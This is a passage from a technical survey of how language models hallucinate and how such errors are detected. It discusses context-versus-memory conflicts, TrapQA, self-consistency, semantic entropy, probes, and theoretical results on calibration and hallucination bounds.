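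Part of the fall comes from how swapping changes the sentences. The paper also reports a clear decline when the second sentence is scored without a premise. But swapping makes the second sentence of every contradictory pair the true statement, which is already the second sentence of the other pairs. Without a premise, the two classes therefore contain identical sentences, and no threshold can do better than 50%. Comparing the original and swapped versions with the premise included avoids this problem, though the model can still copy from the premise in the non-contradictory pairs.

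*Memory vs. Context?* ran a larger test of the same conflict on 31 open-weight models. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. The test included 47,299 such prompts about the capitals of 218 countries, and smaller sets about athletes' sports, authors, company founders, headquarters and official languages.

The researchers scored each prompt in two ways. They let the model write up to ten tokens and searched the text for either answer, and they also compared the log-probabilities of the two answers. The correlation between the two methods was 0.98 for how often a model answered from memory, but 0.73 for how often it followed the context. The main reason for the lower correlation is that models sometimes write a third answer. Comparing only two answers misses this, so it may show a preference for "Warsaw" over "London" when the model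 would write neither.

A model that repeats a false statement from its context, for example by answering "London", may not be overriding its memory, because it may not have the right answer in memory. The researchers checked this by testing recall without any false statement. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the right authors, so their repetition of false claims about authors is little evidence of how they handle a conflict between context and memory. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the capitals and official languages, so false statements about those did conflict with the models' memory.

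Some models also favor the false answer given in a statement even when the statement is negated. With the false statement in the prompt, Pythia 1B gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one on 84% of prompts. When the statement was negated ("the capital is *not*" that city), the figure was still 68%. In Pythia 12B, negation reduced it from 51% to 9%. A negated statement is therefore a useful control for contextual entrainment.

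Unrelated text can also have large effects. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B. The same text reduced that share by 39 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral 3. An experimenter who added evidence of this length without also testing irrelevant text of the same length could mistakenly attribute either change to the evidence.

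The wording of the question mattered even more. Qwen3 14B never preferred the remembered capital when the prompt used the question-and-answer format, but preferred it 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the equivalent for another country). Testing a single wording therefore cannot establish whether a model favors its memory or the context. The three versions of the basic experiment need the same wording, and the result may apply only to that wording.

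### Facts that the model knows but does not use

The tests so far treat memory as either weak or strong. But a model may recall a fact when asked for it and still answer wrongly when a larger question depends on it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrapQA, a benchmark built to find such errors.

Its main part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a short biography that fits both scientists except for one fact, which rules one of them out. One biography describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model must choose between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. In separate conversations, the researchers ask two probe questions, whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did.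 They also repeat the main question with both scientists' profiles in the prompt.

| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, with profiles | Errors when both probes are right | Share of all names-only errors with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% | 55% |
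| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.1% | 0% | 2.6% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 6.2% | 53% |

With the profiles in the prompt, the errors almost disappear, so the models can compare two scientists once they have the facts in front of them. Without the profiles, many errors remain even when the model answers both probes correctly. (Gemini's low error rates are hard to compare with the others because Gemini wrote the questions.)

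The probes have yes-or-no answers, so a model could get both right by luck. But if it knew nothing and said "yes" equally often for both scientists, it would get both wrong as often as both right. With low thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both probes wrong on only 25 questions, yet it made 424 errors with both probes right, so blind guessing can't explain most of those 424 errors. The test does not exclude the possibility that a model might do better than blind guessing by relying on typicality, for example by assuming that the more famous physicist won the prize.

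Gaps in the profiles could also distort the results. If a profile omits a prize, the benchmark may count a correct answer as an error, and that apparent error would disappear when the model is given the same incomplete profile. This should affect errors where the model answered both probes correctly much less, because its answers about both scientists matched the benchmark.

These are still recall errors by this reference's definition, since the prompt does not contain the deciding facts, but weak memory does not cause them. In the earlier mixture of memory and prior, the memory strength $k$ would be high for the probe and low for the main question, although both depend on the same fact. The failure also differs from the one Calderon and colleagues describe, in which a model has encoded a fact but can't produce it when asked directly. Written reasoning can help with both failures. It reduced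 the recall failures of their leading models to 11–12% of facts. On TrapQA, it cut the errors of Claude and DeepSeek by more than two thirds, but it barely helped GPT-5.2 and did not help Gemini.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to a frequent association, such as the one between relativity and Einstein, outweighing the rarer fact that decides the question. This remains a hypothesis because they did not measure how often these associations occur in the training text. A general preference for famous names does not explain the errors, because in every setting models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. With high thinking, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 8.2% of those questions and 13.5% of the others. If an answer prior causes these errors, it must depend on the particular relation and not only on the name.

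Models also fail to apply facts when the deciding information is in the prompt. Hu and colleagues give the example of a car wash 50 metres away, where many models advise walking even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday choices of this kind, Gemini made 18 errors, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182. A careful reader with common sense could derive from the prompt that these answers are wrong.

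*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses a margin like the one in the museum example to sort such cases. It examines questions that a model gets wrong every time with a retrieved text in the prompt, then compares the log-probabilities of the right and the wrong answer without the text. If the model strongly favours the right answer there, the paper blames the text for distracting it. Written in bits, the margin $m$ gives

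$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-m}}$$

which is the probability of the right answer if only those two were possible. A margin of 2 bits gives 0.8. This test uses surprisal to identify the cause of an error, but it needs the right answer to do so.

Other researchers deliberately cause models to make errors despite knowing the answer, as *HACK* (2025) does with typos and misleading personas. But most work on hallucination does not check for such errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title. About 15% concluded that models need outside knowledge, and most of these did not test whether the error disappears with another phrasing, instruction or decoding setting.

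Such errors are hard to detect from the model's output. On the scientist questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53 with Llama 3.1 8B, and the best of three uncertainty methods reached 0.58. A fact-checking model that compared the answer with both profiles reached 0.99. Hu and colleagues did not test surprisal itself.

### Signals inside the model

The model's internal states might show whether an answer came from the context or from memory when the output does not. Liu and colleagues subtract a rescaled parametric knowledge score from an external context score, so a high result suggests that the answer relies on the context. The external context score measures how similar the model's final internal state at an answer token is to the context tokens that received the most attention. The parametric knowledge score measures how much the feedforward layers, which earlier studies link to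 stored facts, change the prediction.

The table shows how often each measure was higher with the correct document than with a false or an irrelevant one, averaged over four models.

| Measure | Correct above false | Correct above irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states before answering | 21% | 79% |
| Confidence the model states after answering | 20% | 66% |
| Combined internal scores | 79% | 84% |
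| Log-probability of the right answer | 85% | 77% |

The figures for stated confidence are low partly because the count ignores ties, so a model that states a confidence of 95 with both documents adds nothing to the total. A fluent false document also gives the model little reason to be less confident.

The log-probability separates correct from false documents slightly better than the internal scores do, but computing it requires the right answer. The internal scores can be computed without the answer, which makes them more useful in practice. However, they measure reliance on the context rather than truth. They may be higher for correct documents because the model's memory and the context then support the same answer. If so, they should work less well for facts that the model never learned.

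Liu and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict, without any document, whether an answer was right. The classifiers used probabilities read from all layers with the logit lens and had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85 on TriviaQA. The most informative features were the entropy and the surprisal at the final layer. But classifiers using only the earlier layers did better than those using only the final one, so some information about errors does not reach the output probabilities. These AUROCs may largely reflect which questions are familiar to the model. They do not show whether a wrong answer came from missing knowledge or from knowledge the model failed to use.

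### Answers for which nobody has the evidence

In ordinary use, a developer has only a question, one answer and its surprisal. The developer can't compute a margin without knowing the right answer, and can't add the true evidence without first finding it. If "five" has a surprisal of 0.5 bits, the model may be recalling the actual closing time or producing a typical one.

If a developer retrieves a document and scores the answer again, a sharp rise in surprisal suggests that the answer conflicts with the document. The rise does not show how the model originally arrived at the answer, and a false document can cause the same rise, as the "Valletta" example shows. A developer who trusts the document can compare the answer with it without measuring surprisal.

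Probe questions can turn some recall errors into derivable ones. If a model names Einstein as the physicist who never won the Nobel Prize, and separately says that Einstein won it, its two answers contradict each other, and no outside source is needed to see this. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low thinking, a program that flagged a TrapQA answer whenever both probes favoured the other scientist would catch 424 of the 699 errors and wrongly flag 16 of the 2,226 right answers.

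But in TrapQA, the fact that decides each question was known in advance, and the probes were written to match. For an ordinary question, someone would first have to work out which facts the answer depends on. When the question asks for a single fact, such as an obscure person's birthplace, there may be no other fact to ask about, and rephrasing the question may only produce the same guess.

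## Why do confident, repeated errors escape detection?

Rephrasing a question or sampling more answers shows whether a model answers consistently, but not whether the answer is true. A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it under every wording with low surprisal, while a model that has only weakly learned a fact may give the right answer in one sample and a wrong one in the next. Surprisal and similar scores measure how strongly the model's probabilities favor an answer, so they detect errors only if the model favors wrong answers less strongly than right ones.

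Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a detector flags all the answers that change when someone rephrases the question, and only those. Ten of the correct answers change. If 20 of the 40 wrong answers also change, the detector catches half of the errors and has an AUROC of 0.67. If only five of them change, the AUROC falls to 0.48. The detector identifies changed answers perfectly in both cases, but in the second it misses 35 errors because the model gives the same wrong answer to both versions of the question.

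### Consistency and correctness in 16 models

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, argue that common detection scores measure consistency, not correctness. They tested 16 open-weight models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on multiple-choice benchmarks, and varied the prompt without changing the question. On TruthfulQA, they arranged the six solved examples that precede each question in 50 orders. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they shuffled the answer options 20 times. On Wiki-FACTOR, where a model must pick the true continuation of a Wikipedia text, they used a program to write ten paraphrases of each text.

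They define a question's self-consistency as the chance that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer, and call the model's answer consistent if this chance is at least 0.8. If 18 of 20 prompts lead to one answer and two to another, the self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so an answer can count as consistent even if it changes for a few prompts.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how often a model changes its answers when the options are reordered. Llama 2 13B Chat got about 35% of the Med-HALT questions right, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points across the 20 orders, yet it changed its answer at least once on 61% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy but changed its answer on only 31%. In one question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy.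 The base version of Llama 3 8B made the same mistake with the original prompt but switched to other drugs when the options were reordered.

To see whether the detection scores track correctness or consistency, the researchers averaged each score separately over each model's right and wrong answers. This gave 16 pairs of averages per benchmark, one for each model. They compared the pairs with a Wilcoxon test, whose p-value is the probability of differences at least this lopsided if the true differences were symmetric around zero. They then repeated the comparison for consistent and inconsistent answers. The table gives the p-values for perplexity and for entropy over the answer options.

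| Benchmark | Perplexity, correctness | Perplexity, consistency | Entropy, correctness | Entropy, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.899 | < 0.001 | 0.063 | < 0.001 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 0.039 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Med-HALT | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.404 | < 0.001 |

The paper also tests a score it calls "surprisal", which is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the question with and without the chosen answer. Only the perplexity columns concern token surprisal. A fourth score is the probability of "Yes" when the model is asked whether its answer is correct. Across all four scores, 11 of the 12 tests for consistency have a p-value below 0.05, compared with 6 of the 12 for correctness.

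The perplexity results fit the kinds of errors in each benchmark. Most errors on TruthfulQA are consistent. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct repeatedly names Rosa Parks as the first person in the civil rights movement who refused to give up her bus seat, although Claudette Colvin did so nine months earlier. Errors on Med-HALT vary much more. When asked for the minimum number of lobes that form a permanent tooth, the same model answers one, two, three or four at different times. A score that responds to inconsistency can therefore find errors on Med-HALT but few on TruthfulQA. Entropy does not fit this explanation, however, because its p-value for correctness is lower on TruthfulQA than on Med-HALT.

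"Consistency, not correctness" is still too strong a summary of these tests. A p-value does not measure the size of a difference. If wrong answers had 1% higher perplexity than right ones in every model, the p-value would be 0.00003, although that gap might be useless for finding errors. Large differences could give a p-value near 1 if wrong answers had higher perplexity in half of the models and lower perplexity in the rest. The averages also omit the spread within each model, so they can't show how well a score ranks individual answers. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may predict more than their test shows.

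Perplexity also has one clear result for correctness, on Med-HALT. An appendix that repeats the tests with a consistency threshold of 0.7 lists a p-value of 0.072 for that comparison, which is odd because the threshold should not affect which answers are right.

Part of the link with consistency comes from the experiment's design. On TruthfulQA and Wiki-FACTOR, the model's answer is the option with the lowest perplexity. If one option has far lower perplexity than the others, a small change to the prompt is unlikely to alter the choice. Every benchmark is also multiple choice, so the results may not apply to answers that a model writes freely.

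Adding evidence to the context can turn a consistent error into an inconsistent one. In a Wiki-FACTOR text about a bar owner named Tarracino, Llama 3 8B Instruct mostly chose a continuation in which he retired in 1992. When the researchers added a search step, it found a document with the right year, 1989, for some paraphrases of the text but not others. The model corrected its answer only when it had that document, and its self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45. A detector based on consistency would now be more likely to flag this question, even though the model answers it correctly more often.

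### What sampling can and cannot add

The semantic entropy method samples several answers to the same prompt and groups them by meaning. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* used it to detect hallucinations. A second model checks each pair of answers for entailment, and answers that entail each other count as having the same meaning.

In the earlier Darwin example, the model gave probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to three wordings of the right answer. If the remaining 0.1 belongs to a single wrong answer, the entropy is 1.85 bits over the wordings but only 0.47 bits over the two meanings. The wrong year had a probability of 0.5 and only one possible wording, so its semantic entropy is at least 1 bit. Semantic entropy therefore correctly ranks the wrong year as riskier than the Darwin answer, whereas surprisal ranked it as safer.

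Sampling a model repeatedly only estimates the model's own distribution over meanings. Even unlimited samples, which would reveal that distribution exactly, would provide no evidence from outside the model. If each draw gives a particular wrong answer with probability $p$, then $k$ independent samples all give it with probability $p^k$. When $p = 0.99$, 15 samples all give that wrong answer 86% of the time.

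Sampling at a low temperature can also hide uncertainty that is visible in the model's original probabilities. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 and its only rival 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the chance that 15 samples all give the likelier answer is 3.5%. A temperature of 0.5 raises that answer's probability to 0.94 and the chance of full agreement to 40%.

Agreement is still often good evidence. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) gave 130 prompts to each of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They sampled five answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and took the most frequent as the model's final answer.

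| Samples | Final answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| At least two differ | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

The error rate was more than six times as high when the samples disagreed as when they agreed. But 40 of the 101 errors came with full agreement, and no score based on these samples could separate them from the 381 correct answers that also had full agreement.

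The entropy of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on arithmetic word problems. It reached 0.96 on instructions such as writing a sentence about the weather without digits, but there a program grouped the answers by whether they obeyed the instruction and graded them by the same rule. A developer with such a program can find the errors directly, without the entropy.

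### Errors that survive 15 samples

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the errors that sampling misses. It calls a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all have the same meaning as that answer. If any sample differs in meaning, the error is inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 7B made 952 self-consistent errors on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 4,638 on TriviaQA.

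Some of these errors repeat common mistakes. For example, a model named aluminium instead of magnesium as the lightest widely used structural metal, and Tan and colleagues found the same claim on blogs and in informal articles. In other errors, a model confuses related concepts, such as when it calls the moon new while the earth is between it and the sun. The answer prior may also cause agreement, since a model may give the same typical answer for every obscure case. Tan and colleagues present their explanations as case studies because they couldn't inspect the training data.

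They then tested detectors on each kind of error separately, with the same number of errors in each test. One detector uses the answer's token probabilities, and another asks the model whether its answer is true. A third is a probe, a small neural network trained on labelled answers to predict errors from the model's internal state at the last token. The table shows AUROCs averaged over two datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

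| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Among detectors that need no labelled answers, semantic entropy is the best at finding inconsistent errors, but it does worse than guessing on self-consistent ones. The definition of self-consistent errors nearly guarantees this, because their samples all agree and so have almost no semantic entropy. Some correct answers vary between samples, which gives them higher entropy and makes them look less reliable than the errors.

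The same selection makes answer probability less useful for detecting errors, because an answer that the model gives in all 15 samples usually has a high probability. With Qwen 2.5 7B on SciQ, the AUROC for probability was only 0.46, so the self-consistent errors tended to be more probable than the right answers. A fairer test of surprisal would compare these errors only with right answers that the model also gave in all 15 samples. Results from Pawar and colleagues suggest that a weak signal would remain, because their token score still tended to be higher for wrong answers when all samples agreed.

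A probe trained on the dataset it was tested on reached an average of 0.81 on self-consistent errors, so the model's internal state contains information about these errors that the output probabilities largely lack. Some of that information may be specific to the dataset rather than about truth in general, because the average fell to 0.75 when the probe was trained on the other dataset.

### A second model as an outside source

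Different models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same self-consistent error as Qwen 2.5 7B on 15.9% of the SciQ questions and 5.4% of the TriviaQA questions that Qwen got consistently wrong. The overlap with Qwen 2.5 7B was larger for Qwen 2.5 14B, a model from the same family, at 28.7% on SciQ and 13.6% on TriviaQA.

Tan and colleagues therefore propose a cross-model probe. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and another probe predicts from the second model's internal state whether the answer is wrong. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the error scores from the two probes, the combined score is

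$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_1 + \lambda\,s_2$$

where the researchers choose the weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, on separate validation questions. With probes trained on the same dataset, this raised the average AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86. With probes trained on the other dataset, it rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

Much of the benefit may come from using a model with more knowledge. In an earlier version of the paper, Tan and colleagues also give results for the second model's probe alone, on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to SciQ questions.

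| Second model | First model's probe | Second model's probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.825 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.825 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

With Qwen 2.5 72B, the best weight was $\lambda = 1$, which leaves the first model out. The two small models helped even though their own probes did slightly worse than the first model's, so their mistakes must have been partly different from its probe's.

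The cross-model probe works because the second model's parameters can hold evidence that the first model lacks. The probe should help least with misconceptions so common in training text that both models have learned them. It also requires labelled answers and access to at least one model's internal states, which providers of closed models generally don't offer.

### Confident errors despite knowledge

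A model can also be confidently wrong about a fact it usually recalls. *HACK*, which follows the paper *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, sorts hallucinations by whether the model can recall the correct answer and by how certain it is of the wrong one. The main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

To test whether a model knew a fact, the researchers asked the question with three solved examples and collected one greedy answer and five samples. They counted the fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none was. Few questions fell in between. On TriviaQA, about two thirds of the facts were known and 30% were unknown. On Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google, about a third were known and 60% to 64% were unknown.

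The researchers then asked about the known facts again with different prompts, and even harmless prompts caused errors. Llama first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses. Error rates on the known facts ranged from 4% to 14%, depending on the model, dataset and type of prompt.

Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts were confident. The paper measures certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by the gap between the two most probable tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, it sets the threshold that best separates right from wrong answers in samples of equal size. The share of confident errors depends heavily on the measure. For the base version of Mistral on Natural Questions, it was 40% by token probability but 20% by semantic entropy.

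Instruction tuning made Mistral more confident in its errors. In the base model, about 20% of the errors had a first token with a probability of 0.5 or more (a surprisal of at most 1 bit). In the tuned model, about 20% had a first token with a probability of 0.9 or more (at most about 0.15 bits). A surprisal threshold that catches most errors in a base model could therefore miss many in its tuned version.

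The confident errors also tended to recur when the prompt changed. For each pair of prompt types, the researchers divided the number of questions with a confident error under both by the number with one under either. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, this overlap averaged 41% for the base version of Mistral, compared with 14% for randomly chosen errors. For Llama, it was 26%, compared with 5%. Changing the prompt is therefore least likely to expose the errors that surprisal misses.

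The researchers used steering to check whether they had correctly sorted facts into those the model knew and those it didn't. They computed the average difference between the model's internal states for right and wrong answers, and added it to the outputs of 48 attention heads while the model answered. Since this adds no new facts, it should help mainly when the model already has the right one. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts (the introduction gives a maximum of 22%) and less than 8% of those on unknown facts. This supports the distinction, but steering left about four in five of the errors on known facts uncorrected. It may also have worked better on known facts because it undid the effect of the new prompt, since the model had answered those questions correctly under the old one.

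Methods that decline to answer when certainty is low did much worse on the confident errors than on errors in general. This was almost inevitable because the errors were selected for high confidence. Selection had a similar effect on semantic entropy in the study by Tan and colleagues. Linear probes of the internal state lost much less accuracy, which again suggests that the internal state contains some information about the model's errors that is missing from its output.

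The main limitation of *HACK* is that it provoked the errors by changing prompts. A developer therefore can't use its figures of 9% to 43% to predict what share of errors in ordinary use will be confident ones about known facts.

### When wrong answers scatter

Some errors vary between samples, and that variation is useful. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions about recurring events in 2020 and 2022, such as who received the Nobel Peace Prize, to ten base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They collected 150 answers to each question from every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the 300,000 answers and matched human labels on 88% of a sample of 1,000.

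The analysis covers only questions to which a model gave both right and wrong answers. A sentence encoder turned each answer into a vector of 384 numbers, with similar meanings close together. Right answers usually clustered more tightly than wrong ones. For example, if the question is who won the 2020 Nobel Peace Prize, every right answer names the World Food Programme, while wrong answers can name different people or organizations.

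The pattern was weaker on questions that a model mostly got wrong. For four of the ten models, the difference in spread on these questions was not statistically significant. These models may have repeated the same wrong answer more often, which would make the wrong answers cluster too.

Ricco and colleagues attribute the errors to unstable retrieval, reasoning that a model that sometimes gives the right answer must know it. That inference is uncertain. If a model guesses among plausible winners and gives the right one a probability of 5%, it will produce about seven or eight right answers in 150 samples without remembering the event. An occasional right answer is much weaker evidence of knowledge than the six right answers out of six that *HACK* requires.

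The difference in spread is also too small to identify wrong answers by itself. The average distance between a right and a wrong answer was only 1.13 times the average distance between two answers of the same kind. The researchers used labelled answers to find the direction in the encoder's space that best separates right answers from wrong ones. When two thirds of the answers to a question were labelled, this method classified the rest with 87% accuracy, and 30 to 50 labels per question worked nearly as well. A version of semantic entropy adapted to judge individual answers reached 78.5% without such labels.

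The best direction for one question was almost unrelated to the best direction for another, so each question needs its own labels. The method can sort a large collection of answers to one question after someone has checked a few dozen of them, but it can't classify a single answer to a new question.

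## Is a calibrated model's surprisal a guide to truth?

A model is calibrated on a set of answers when its confidence matches its accuracy over the whole set. For example, if it gives every answer a probability of 0.9 and nine in ten are right, it is perfectly calibrated. The probabilities then show how common errors are, but they give no information about which answers are wrong because they are all the same.

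### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, a researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. The table shows 100 invented answers.

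| Confidence | Surprisal | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.51 bits | 40 | 14 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.74 bits | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 bits | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.06. This model is well calibrated on its least confident answers and overconfident on the rest. The ECE can depend on how the answers are binned, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out.

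### An accurate base rate

The earlier example of obscure Brazilian footballers shows that a calibrated model's probabilities may not separate correct answers from errors. If a model gives "São Paulo" as the birthplace of 100 of them, each time with a probability of 0.35, and 35 were born there, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is only 0.5. A reader can infer from the probability that about 65 answers are wrong, but not which ones.

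A very poorly calibrated model can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If another model gave 0.6 to the 35 right answers and 0.5 to the 65 wrong ones, its ECE would be 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.65 × 0.5 ≈ 0.47. Yet its AUROC would be 1, and a threshold of 0.55 would catch every error.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the forecast to decide when to carry an umbrella.

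For a perfectly calibrated model, discrimination depends on how widely its confidence varies. A model that gives each of 100 answers a confidence of 0.5 and gets 50 right has an AUROC of 0.5. If it instead gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 of them right, and gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.1 and gets 5 right, its AUROC is 0.90. Its accuracy is 50% and its ECE is zero in both cases. Confidence varies like this when a test mixes remembered and guessed answers, as with the famous and obscure players earlier.

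Calibration also depends on which questions are chosen. If a tester chose only players born outside São Paulo, the same answers, each with probability 0.35, would all be wrong. So a model can be well calibrated on ordinary trivia but badly calibrated on TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions.

### Why pretraining favours calibration

Pretraining minimizes the average surprisal of the training text, and a miscalibrated model can lower that average simply by adjusting its confidence. Suppose a model faces many questions with two possible answers, gives its preferred answer 0.7, and is right 60% of the time. The right answer then has an average surprisal of

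$$0.6 \times 0.51 + 0.4 \times 1.74 \approx 1.00 \text{ bits}$$

Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the average surprisal to 0.97 bits, and no other fixed value does better. The average would fall further if the model could distinguish the 60% of cases from the 40%. If its parameters contain nothing that separates them, 0.6 is the best probability it can assign.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this argument. A model's confidence in its most likely answer is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment that depends only on that confidence would lower the loss. The researchers conjecture that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn, and that the adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before writing the first token, how likely it is to give each answer.

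### Tokens and answers

A model is calibrated on tokens if its probabilities match how often tokens come next in the text, so that 35% of the tokens it gives a probability of 0.35 are the ones that come next. This kind of calibration is weak evidence that a model's statements are true. Kalai and Vempala point out that old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated on tokens and yet produce mostly gibberish.

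Calibration on answers requires adding up the probabilities of each answer's different wordings. In the earlier Darwin example, the three right wordings had a total probability of 0.9, but the most likely one had only 0.4. If the model is right on nine out of ten such questions, it is calibrated on answers, but a developer who estimates its confidence from the surprisal of "Charles Darwin" will think the model far less reliable than it is. The two kinds of calibration coincide on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single letter.

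Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration on whole answers. They sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two datasets of factual questions and two of mathematics. When base models answered in a phrase or a sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated without being trained for it. This supports the theory, but the tests measured confidence as a share of sampled answers, not as the surprisal of one wording.

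### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Calibration can itself cause false answers. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur about that often in the language it was trained on. Much of that language consists of unremarkable details, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A calibrated model must therefore also generate new statements of this type, and almost all the possible ones are false.

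Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in their 2025 paper, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in April 2026 as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They relate writing true statements to the easier task of recognizing them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. A test set consists half of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in text, and half of errors drawn at random. A classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, which is the same as a surprisal below $\log_2|E|$ bits. If the classifier gets a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the test set wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the share of errors in text sampled from the model is at least

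$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration at this one threshold. It is the difference between how often the model's own text exceeds the threshold and how often the training text does.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$, at least twice its share of the test set. If the classifier rejects valid statements, the model gives those statements low probability. A calibrated model generates low-probability text about as often as such text occurs in the training data. But there are too few valid statements, at such low probabilities, to account for most of this output, so most of it is false.

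A model asked for the birthday of someone who does not appear in the training data might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test set wrong. With $\delta = 0$, the bound on the model's error rate is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%. Because the classifier is a surprisal detector, the theorem implies that a calibrated model must generate false statements where this threshold on surprisal cannot separate them from true ones.

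### The singleton bound

Predicting an error rate also requires knowing how many facts the training data lacks. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 out of 100 mentions of birthdays concern people whose birthday is mentioned only once, then roughly 20% of further mentions would concern someone new. The predicted errors are mostly about people missing from the training data, and the people mentioned once are used to estimate how many are missing.

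For $N$ training examples, of which a share $\text{sr}$ are such singletons, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

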